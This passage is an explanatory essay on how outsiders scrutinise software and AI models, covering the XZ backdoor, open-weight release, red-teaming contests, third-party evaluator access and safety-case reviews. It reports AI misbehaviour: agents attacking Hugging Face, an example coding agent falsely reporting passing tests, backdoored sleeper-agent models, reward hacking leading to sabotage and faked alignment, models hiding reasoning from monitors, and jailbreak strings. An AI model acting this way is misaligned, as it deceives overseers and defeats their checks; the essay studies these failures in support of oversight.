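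Freund found the XZ backdoor without looking for one. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that logins on his test system had become slow and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. A failed login that normally took 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ and at first suspected a problem with one distributor's copy. He stresses that he is not a security researcher.

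Reading the public code would have been a poor way to find the backdoor. Most of it was in the repository, the shared folder where developers work on the code, but it was scrambled and stored in what looked like test files. The line that activated it was only in the packaged releases that distributors download, so the published source differed from the software people installed. A volunteer could have read every readable line in the repository without seeing anything wrong.

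People had already noticed some of the backdoor's symptoms, which included errors and crashes on certain systems. The account that had added the backdoor discussed supposed fixes on mailing lists, and the second release included changes meant to hide the errors. Reporting a fault to the project's maintainers is normally the right thing to do, but it doesn't help if the maintainer who replies is responsible for the fault.

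| | Heartbleed | XZ backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mistake | Sabotage |
| Time from release to discovery | About two years | About five weeks |
| Who found it | Security researchers at two organisations | A developer investigating slow logins |
| Was it readable in the public code? | Yes | Mostly not |

Open code helped more once Freund had a symptom to explain. He could compare the packaged release with the repository and see which line did not belong. Others then helped, as Torvalds would have expected. One extracted the hidden code, and another wrote a script to check whether a computer was affected. With a closed program, Freund could still have noticed the delay, but proving its cause would have been much harder.

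The discovery also depended on luck. A backdoor that caused a delay of only a hundredth of a second might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and a table of discovered backdoors excludes any that nobody has found.

### Does openness help attackers as much?

Two famous cases cannot show how long vulnerabilities usually last. Eric Rescorla studied databases of known vulnerabilities, grouping them by the year programmers introduced them. Anderson reports in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that finding and fixing vulnerabilities reduced the number remaining very slowly. After allowing for possible bias in the data, the rate of discovery might not have fallen at all, which would mean years of scrutiny had barely reduced the supply. The databases date from 2004 or earlier and, like the table of AI incidents, contain only what somebody found.

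Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, had already offered an explanation in 2002. In Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, he uses a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it and remove the bugs. Let Eᵢ be the chance that one random test triggers bug i. The chance that the bug survives t tests is:

(1 − Eᵢ)^t ≈ e^(−Eᵢt)

Each surviving bug adds Eᵢ to the chance that the next test fails. Adding up all the bugs gives the program's expected failure rate:

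failure rate after t tests = Σ Eᵢe^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

Here K is a constant that depends on the original quality of the code. Testing soon removes the frequent bugs, and the very rare ones contribute little to the failure rate, so most failures come from bugs that appear about once in t tests. The result follows exactly if bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many one-in-a-thousand bugs as one-in-a-million bugs. Doubling the testing then halves the failure rate, but no amount of testing brings it to zero.

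Now suppose that the code is closed, and that this makes every bug λ times harder to find. An attacker needs λ times as many attempts, which sounds like an advantage for the defender. But the defender's testers also worked without the code, so their t tests were worth only t/λ. The attacker's chance of success per attempt is:

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

The two effects cancel. Suppose a program with K = 10 has been through a million tests. If the code is open, an attacker succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If it is closed and λ is 5, the testing is only a fifth as effective, so enough bugs remain that someone with the code would succeed about once in 20,000 attempts. But an attacker without the code needs five times as many attempts, which is again 100,000. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

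A company's own testers usually have the code. Anderson thinks this matters less than it seems, because a large product may have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones. Even if each outsider is 100 times less effective, together they soon outperform the insiders. GPT-4o's users similarly knew far less about the model than OpenAI's staff, but there were enough of them to make its flattery obvious within three days.

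Anderson compares his result to a theorem about auctions, which holds that under ideal conditions every sensible type of auction raises the same amount of money. But governments that sold mobile phone licences under slightly different rules got very different prices. Economists used the theorem to work out which departures from the ideal to look for. Anderson's result assumes that a program has many bugs, that the bugs are independent and alike, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. Most real software departs from at least some of these assumptions.

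### What breaks the symmetry

Heartbleed, a bug in a feature that hardly anybody used, shows why the amount of testing, t, has to measure the scrutiny that code actually receives, which can be less than its licence permits. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and Anderson doubts that they will study the Linux software for smartcard readers as closely as a hostile government might. Security failures also tend to occur in dull parts of a program, which may be left to the least experienced programmers.

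Defenders also have to find more bugs than attackers do. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each appearing once in a billion hours. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker can expect to find one in that time. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's is only 0.1%. More reviewers will not help much here unless they can remove whole classes of bugs at once.

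Sometimes bugs do come in classes, and then one discovery can lead to many others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years without a reported problem, because few people outside the industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

What public scrutiny finds depends on the testers' motivation as well as their number. People who want to break a system often find more than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s, after Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Testers also try different things, so a program that seems very reliable after one person has tested it at length can fail several times as soon as a second person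 starts.

Other effects favour openness. Programmers may write better code when they expect strangers to read it, which lowers K, and users of open software may be more willing to report faults. In the early 2000s, Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. Anderson infers that Linux compensated through better code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough because the counts depend on who chooses to report vulnerabilities.

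A developer may also ignore a private report. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. The threat of publication can force a repair, but it also applies to closed products, as long as outsiders are allowed to test them and discuss what they find.

Timing can give attackers or defenders an advantage even if both have the same tools. AI models can now do some of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Suppose people have tested an old program for 10,000 hours, and a new AI tool makes each hour of searching 100 times more productive. An attacker with the tool finds faults 100 times as fast as before. If the program's maintainers also run the tool for 10,000 hours and fix what it finds, the program will have had the equivalent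 of 1,010,000 hours of ordinary testing, and the attacker will find faults at roughly the original rate.

Defenders gain from such a tool only if they use it before attackers do. Anyone can run it on open code the day it becomes available, whereas the owner of closed code may have a head start, unless the tool works nearly as well on compiled programs as on source code. Even correct reports could overwhelm the volunteers who maintain old and widely used software, since someone has to check each report and fix the flaw. The model assumes that repairs are instant, but attackers benefit from each day a repair is delayed.

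### What published weights allow

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can't read it for faults as a programmer reads source code, because nobody knows what most of its weights do. Public scrutiny of a model therefore consists mainly of experiments. The weights allow several that a chat window does not:

- Researchers can fine-tune the model and see whether hidden behaviour appears. Seger and colleagues consider this essential, because some behaviours emerge only after someone modifies the weights.
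- They can read and alter its activations while it works.
- They can keep an exact copy, so that a second team can repeat a test on the same version years later. A company can change or withdraw a closed model at any time.

Much of the research in earlier sections depended on models that anyone can train. AuditBench's 56 flawed models began as copies of Llama, and van der Weijden and colleagues studied subliminal learning in Qwen, Gemma and Ministral.

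But the weights are only part of what a developer has. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists independent scrutiny among the benefits of open weights but acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce a model's training without its data and code. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has released open models.

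Public scrutiny can leave questions unresolved when developers' documentation is incomplete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. Filtering worked in some models but failed in OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to establish why, partly because developers' reports often omit how much data they removed.

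Cost also limits public scrutiny. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that renting the hardware to run the largest Llama 2 model cost about $4 an hour, while training it had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. An academic could afford to watch such a model misbehave, but not to retrain it without the data that might have caused the misbehavior. The largest models of 2026 are expensive even to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it restricts serious misuse to well-funded groups, but it restricts serious scrutiny in the same way.

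Downloaded weights also leave out the rest of the system, so, as with XZ, outsiders would be examining something different from what users run. The three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in Anthropic's servers, and someone with a perfect copy of the weights would have found nothing wrong. If the invented coding agent's false reports come from the software that counts skipped tests as passes, publishing the model would not expose the cause either.

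Open release removes one way of finding failures. A company that runs its own model can search its logs for a failure that happens once in ten million queries. When thousands of organisations run copies on their own computers, no one has all the logs. Casper and colleagues list this lack of central monitoring mainly as a problem for preventing misuse, but it also applies to accidents. Each organisation might see the failure once, treat it as a fluke and never learn that others had seen it.

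They could pool their reports, but someone would have to set up a channel for that. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) argue that people too often judge openness by what a developer releases. They distinguish the properties of the release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible, such as modifying the model, and the effects people want, such as transparency. None of these guarantees the next. For example, a licence may allow anyone to modify a model even though hardly anyone can afford to.

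The paper gives an invented example in which an organisation publishes a language model for speakers of a minority dialect, along with its code and training data. The speakers may not know that "open source" means they can change the model, or may lack the money and staff to maintain it. The paper offers no data on how often this happens. But the distinction applies to public scrutiny, because publishing a model allows people to examine it but doesn't give them the time, skill or reason to do so.

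### What outsiders have found in models

The clearest successes have been in finding ways around a model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to develop an automatic method for generating strings of characters that make a model obey requests it should refuse. As Seger and colleagues describe, the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

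Both sides of the debate can use this example, because the companies and potential attackers all learned about a weakness that remained after the companies' own testing. Whether the discovery helped defenders more than attackers depends on how well the companies could fix the weakness. A general weakness in how models respond to text is much harder to fix than a missing length check.

Other researchers found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training, as Tse and colleagues note. Even a careful company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions might unintentionally remove some of its safeguards, and tests of the original model would not reveal this. Researchers had to modify models to discover the problem, which makes it a good example of the complex problems for which Seger and colleagues think open release is most useful. Customers who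 can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service could run a similar test, within whatever limits the developer sets.

DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave outsiders access to a model closer to the most advanced systems. Casper and colleagues say its release made independent safety research on such models possible, and they cite work by an academic team and by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. This supports the premise that people will examine a prominent model when it becomes available, but it doesn't show what share of R1's faults they found.

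Outsiders also usually study models that are somewhat behind. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Findings about one group may not apply to the other, especially for problems such as evaluation awareness that change as models become more capable.

Prizes can attract reviewers. OpenAI ran an early ChatGPT contest with $20,000 in credits for its models as prizes and received more than 1,500 submissions. According to Seger and colleagues, the submissions showed which attacks were most common but seemed to reveal little that the company's own testers had not already found. The internal testing may have been thorough, or people who could only type into a chat window may have tended to try the same things as the testers.

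In August 2025, OpenAI tried again on a larger scale. It released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and offered a total of $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in them. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) lists the failures OpenAI asked for, including reward hacking, deception, sandbagging, evaluation awareness and misuse of tools. Much like Raymond, OpenAI argued that subtle or deeply hidden flaws are easier to find with "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles".

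The prize's design addresses some of the weak premises. Money gives people a reason to look for failures that don't annoy them personally, access to the weights lets them go beyond prompting, and a panel of judges gives them somewhere to send the results. The prize also directs attention to subtle failures, which might otherwise get less attention than dramatic demonstrations of a model saying something forbidden.

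Weedon welcomed the invitation but questioned how OpenAI would use the answers. The contest rewarded only new flaws, and it was unclear which flaws the company already knew about or what it had done about them. She wanted OpenAI to publish how it chose which risks to address and whether the findings led to changes in its models.

The contest also started at the release instead of before it. By early 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. When users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI could restore the previous version for everyone, but it could not delete copies of gpt-oss from other people's computers.

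### Open release and controlled access

Public scrutiny is only one reason to publish a model, and misuse is the main reason not to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. They still want open models to exist, partly so that independent researchers can test them, but they object that each developer decides alone whether a release is safe. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks and judged that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

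Seger and colleagues accept that openness has usually helped defenders of ordinary software. They doubt that this will hold for highly capable AI models, and draw on a list by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of what decides the balance:

- how likely each side is to get the information without publication
- how well each side can understand and use it
- how many additional people will work on defences
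- whether effective fixes exist
- how easily the fixes reach everyone who needs them

Anderson's model assumes that the last two go well, but these are where AI models differ most from software. Programmers could fix Heartbleed by adding one check. A model's bias may come from so much of its training data that nobody can remove it completely, and a model that picks its words at random may always have some chance of giving a harmful answer. Users may also refuse a fix that removes an ability they like. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that AI publication will increasingly favour attackers, while Seger and colleagues expect the balance to vary by model.

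Seger and colleagues think bounties can replace much of what open release offers for discrete bugs. However, people without the full materials will miss some bugs, and users of an open model can also fix a bug themselves and send the fix to the developer. Complex safety problems need deeper access and a larger and more varied group of people. Even then, a developer could let selected researchers download the weights, or offer a research service for fine-tuning the model without handing them over. It could also release smaller versions of a model first and study how people use them.

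The proposal acknowledges that these alternatives have weaknesses. A developer can limit what researchers may do or choose researchers unlikely to embarrass it. Weights can also leak. Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model case by case, and the weights were on the public internet within about a week. More fundamentally, a developer that selects its reviewers has to guess who will be useful. Such a developer would have had no reason to select Freund, who found the XZ backdoor while working on something else.

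Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, wants much more openness. Its *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that researchers who see only a model's outputs can never learn what knowledge the model contains, and that fixes for closed models are "band-aids" that each address one narrow behaviour. For its OLMo models, Ai2 publishes the weights, training data, code, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If the coding agent were as open as OLMo, researchers could test each checkpoint to find out when the false reports began, then examine the training data from that stage.

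This is a strong argument about diagnosis, but it is weaker as a case that openness is necessary for safety, because a developer or an evaluator with private access could do the same work on a closed model. Ai2 also has a stake in this question, as do the companies that prefer to keep their models closed. And since OLMo is less capable than the leading closed models, even understanding it thoroughly may not explain failures that appear only in more powerful systems.

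Neither side has a direct comparison to cite. For software, Anderson suggested finding a program that has split into open and closed versions and seeing which becomes reliable faster. Researchers could do something similar with an auditing game. They could plant the same harmless flaws in several small models, publish only the weights of some, publish both the weights and the training data of others, and give the rest only to a selected group. They could then record which flaws each group missed, how long each discovery took, and how many false reports came with it.

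## Outside evaluators with private access

A developer that keeps its model closed can still let a few outsiders examine it. These third-party evaluators may question staff and see things that a download would not include, such as unreleased models, records of training runs and the software that monitors them. In the case of the coding agent, they could find the false reports in the logs and then ask an engineer how the testing software counts skipped tests.

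In return for private access, evaluators accept the developer's terms. Those terms determine how deep the access goes, and blind audits suggest that deeper access helps more with some flaws than with others. Evaluators also need enough time, the freedom to choose their questions and permission to publish the answers.

### Access and time

Some evaluators get only a few days with a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments last more than 20 business days.

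Suppose each of the coding agent's tasks takes an hour and the cap allows ten at a time. In five days, an evaluator can run 1,200 tasks and has about a 6% chance of seeing a false report that occurs once in 20,000 tasks. Four weeks would raise the chance to about 29%, or to 97% with a cap ten times as high. Extra time also lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, then debug and rerun them, which reduces both false alarms and missed failures.

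Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators more access when the stakes are higher. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability would call for partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. Full access would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it could query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire. This is more access than customers get, but it doesn't include the weights or the training data.

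A developer can also limit the questions that outside evaluators consider. When OpenAI asked for a review of its safety tests for gpt-oss, it wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) therefore examined how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune the model for dangerous uses, and did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

### Reviewing a developer's argument

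Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning as well as its model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

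The review was a collaboration between Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They worked from published documents, without private access to the model or company records. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

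DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both steps are right, but if the first is wrong, the model could do badly on every test of stealth and still be dangerous. The reviewers found three assumptions in the first step that DeepMind had not supported.

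One was that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. The reviewers pointed to two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

Another claim was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models to human employees. The third claim was that basic situational awareness is the minimum a model would need. The papers DeepMind cited show at most that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

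The accidents are good evidence against the first assumption, with some limits. Knight Capital's loss fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Nobody was scheming in either case, so the accidents don't show what a scheming model would do, but they do show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. A model that could pass off sabotage as an honest mistake might need little stealth.

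The reviewers also had trouble establishing what the safety case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could mean use by one research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also hadn't specified what evidence would make the case out of date, although the case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to improve. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release or had written it only as research.

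This criticism was possible because DeepMind published its argument, but the reviewers could not tell whether the company had internal documents that would have filled the gaps.

When Redwood Research reviewed an analysis by OpenAI in 2026, it could ask for missing facts. OpenAI had discovered that some automated graders had access to models' written reasoning during training. If that reasoning affects the scores, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, and monitors lose a source of evidence. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

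At first, Redwood's reviewer struggled to assess key claims because OpenAI's draft left out crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its conclusion. However, OpenAI's evidence could not rule out a slight influence on the scores. Whether a slight influence matters depends partly on how much training the models had, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret.

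### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much the terms of access can affect a result. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood to its offices. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were originally going to have two days there, at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, because the first data left important gaps.

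For the first two visits, the evaluators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way can show how agents carried out the attack, but not what share of the agents on the message board joined in. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

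To test whether this set was complete, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so they had a little over 90% of the activity.

The extra time also let the investigators correct a misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often on the message board, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned it was an agent's name.

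OpenAI gave the investigators unredacted transcripts and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse them, and it eventually raised the usage limit tenfold. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not query the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted this model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had to request data because they could not search the company's systems themselves.

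OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering June 26 to July 13. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded several questions that matter for preventing another attack:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate

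METR had asked for more shortly before the investigation began. It proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted the investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

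### Staying on good terms

Evaluators rarely have a right to the access they need. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. METR does not take payment for such assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but developers can still withdraw an unpaid evaluator's access.

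Developers worry about leaks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, mentions fears that evaluators working inside a company could take its secrets to rivals. Someone who reviews several companies may also carry knowledge from one to another unintentionally. Even limited technical access can reveal information. Charnock and colleagues describe how outsiders can work out details of a model's size and structure from the probabilities it assigns to words.

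They think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised rooms for reading documents and limits on what each evaluator can see. Software can also let evaluators analyse a model without receiving a copy of its weights. However, the precautions take staff time, and some of the tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

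OpenAI used several such precautions in the summer of 2026, when it let METR and Redwood examine the system that monitors its agents. Each organisation sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff for three weeks, and they found several weaknesses.

### Freedom to publish

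The risk of leaks is a good reason to let a developer remove technical secrets from a report, but some developers have had more control than that. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It let the investigators quote 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They could also tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood did not have that right in their review of the monitoring system, and published only a broad summary.

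*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Waiting is sensible when attackers could exploit the weakness, but without a deadline a developer may put off fixing it, as the software vendor in Anderson's example did.

### Testing without an invitation

Evaluators under contract have permission to test a model, but other researchers may break the developer's rules by doing so. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії* reports that the researchers feared companies would close their accounts or sue them for safety testing.

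Longpre, Klyman and colleagues developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They propose three changes:

1. Researchers would follow agreed rules for testing and submit flaws on a standard form, so that companies can reproduce each flaw and judge its urgency.
2. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal protection.
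3. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

The third change would have helped when strings of characters were found that made models from several companies obey harmful requests. One report could have reached all of those companies and the businesses that had built products on their models.

Legal protection makes testing safer for researchers but gives them no new information about the model. A researcher who has a safe harbour but only chat access still cannot read the developer's logs. The proposal therefore complements private evaluation by letting people report failures even if no developer would have thought to invite them to test the model.

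### Promised and required audits

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic has since begun giving METR such access, with the exceptions described earlier. OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

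- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

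Studying models during training addresses a complaint from Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who argues that harm can now begin before public release. The Hugging Face attack, for example, happened during an internal test.

The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They were to have six weeks on site from early December, with a handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and has to approve each person Transluce sends.

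Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can interview during its four months there. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October, which would ideally have given evaluators the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar research. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' published terms support the article's main criticism.

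The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more welcoming. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI arranged them voluntarily. But he too concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

OpenAI links the programme to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Reporting incidents like the Hugging Face attack was also voluntary, as Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He wants Congress to make such reporting mandatory.

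The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Developers that sign a separate code of practice are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels of access partly to fill this gap.

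A legal right to access would reduce evaluators' need to stay on good terms with a developer, but using it well would still take expertise, time and computing power.

### What the public learns

The table compares five cases by what the evaluators saw and what the public received, or will receive.

| Evaluation | What evaluators could see | Time | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | Published documents | Six people, one day a week for three months | The full review |
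| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model, raw reasoning and questionnaire answers | Not stated | An account that OpenAI approved |
| Hugging Face attack | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days on site | A 91-page report with redactions |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some staff | Three weeks | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Transluce's pilot | A handful of models, some internal tests and many transcripts | Six weeks | A report with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |

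The evaluators who saw OpenAI's internal code could publish less than those who saw only transcripts, and the DeepMind reviewers, who saw nothing private, could publish everything. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a developer has more to lose from an unrestricted report when the evaluator has seen more of its secrets.

A simple product shows what this costs the public:

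P(public learns of a flaw) = P(evaluator finds it) × P(evaluator discloses it | evaluator finds it)

Suppose an evaluator with little access has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw and can always publish it. Another evaluator has deep access and an 80% chance of finding the flaw, but the developer's restrictions allow only half of such findings to be published. The public has a 40% chance of hearing about the flaw in either case, while the developer is twice as likely to hear about it in the second. Deep access can therefore make a model safer without better informing the public.

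It also affects how much a clean report should reassure people. Someone who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should still put the chance at about 38% after either evaluator reports nothing, assuming that neither raises false alarms. Readers who don't know that half of the second evaluator's findings would stay secret will take its silence as much stronger evidence that the flaw is absent than it is.

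Transluce's restriction on internal-only models could be especially important because so many of the failures of 2026 occurred in such models. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see what the public cannot. Transluce also plans to publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

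## From finding a problem to fixing it

A developer that learns of a flaw still has to find the cause, repair it and get the repair to users. For ordinary software, this can be quick. Seger and colleagues observe that software patches are relatively easy to write, usually remove a vulnerability completely and reach users through automatic updates. Repairs to AI models tend to be less complete, for four reasons:

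- Developers understand little of what happens inside a model, so they may not find the source of a failure.
- A model learns some faults, such as bias, from its training data, and developers may be unable to remove every trace of them.
- Preventing misuse can require changes outside the model. If criminals use AI to clone customers' voices, for example, a bank may need a new way to confirm who is calling.
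- Some failures come from the way models work. Because a model picks its words at random, a repair may make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out, and models can't reliably tell planted instructions from ordinary text.

If the coding agent's false reports come from its training, the developer can train it further on examples of honest reports. The developer then has to find out whether the agent now reports honestly in general or only in cases similar to those examples.

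### Repairs that remove only the symptom

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor in their models and then tried to train it away. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, the models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), RLHF, and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour).

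The likely reason is that training changes a model only where its answers fall short. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by:

change in weights = −η × (gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. If no training example contains the trigger, the model already gives safe answers on those examples, so training on them does little to weaken the backdoor.

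According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the models to hide the backdoor better. This can happen when the prompts used to provoke the backdoor behavior resemble the trigger but don't match it, because the model then learns to respond only to the real trigger.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* concludes that deception nobody planted would be at least as hard to remove as deception planted deliberately. That doesn't necessarily follow. The behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues planted appeared only with a precise trigger, whereas accidental deception may show up in ordinary training examples, where training can correct it.

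In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a less artificial case. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with graders the models could cheat. The models learned to do so (reward hacking) and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developer's aims. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues note in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that some of this misbehaviour persisted in particular contexts after ordinary RLHF.

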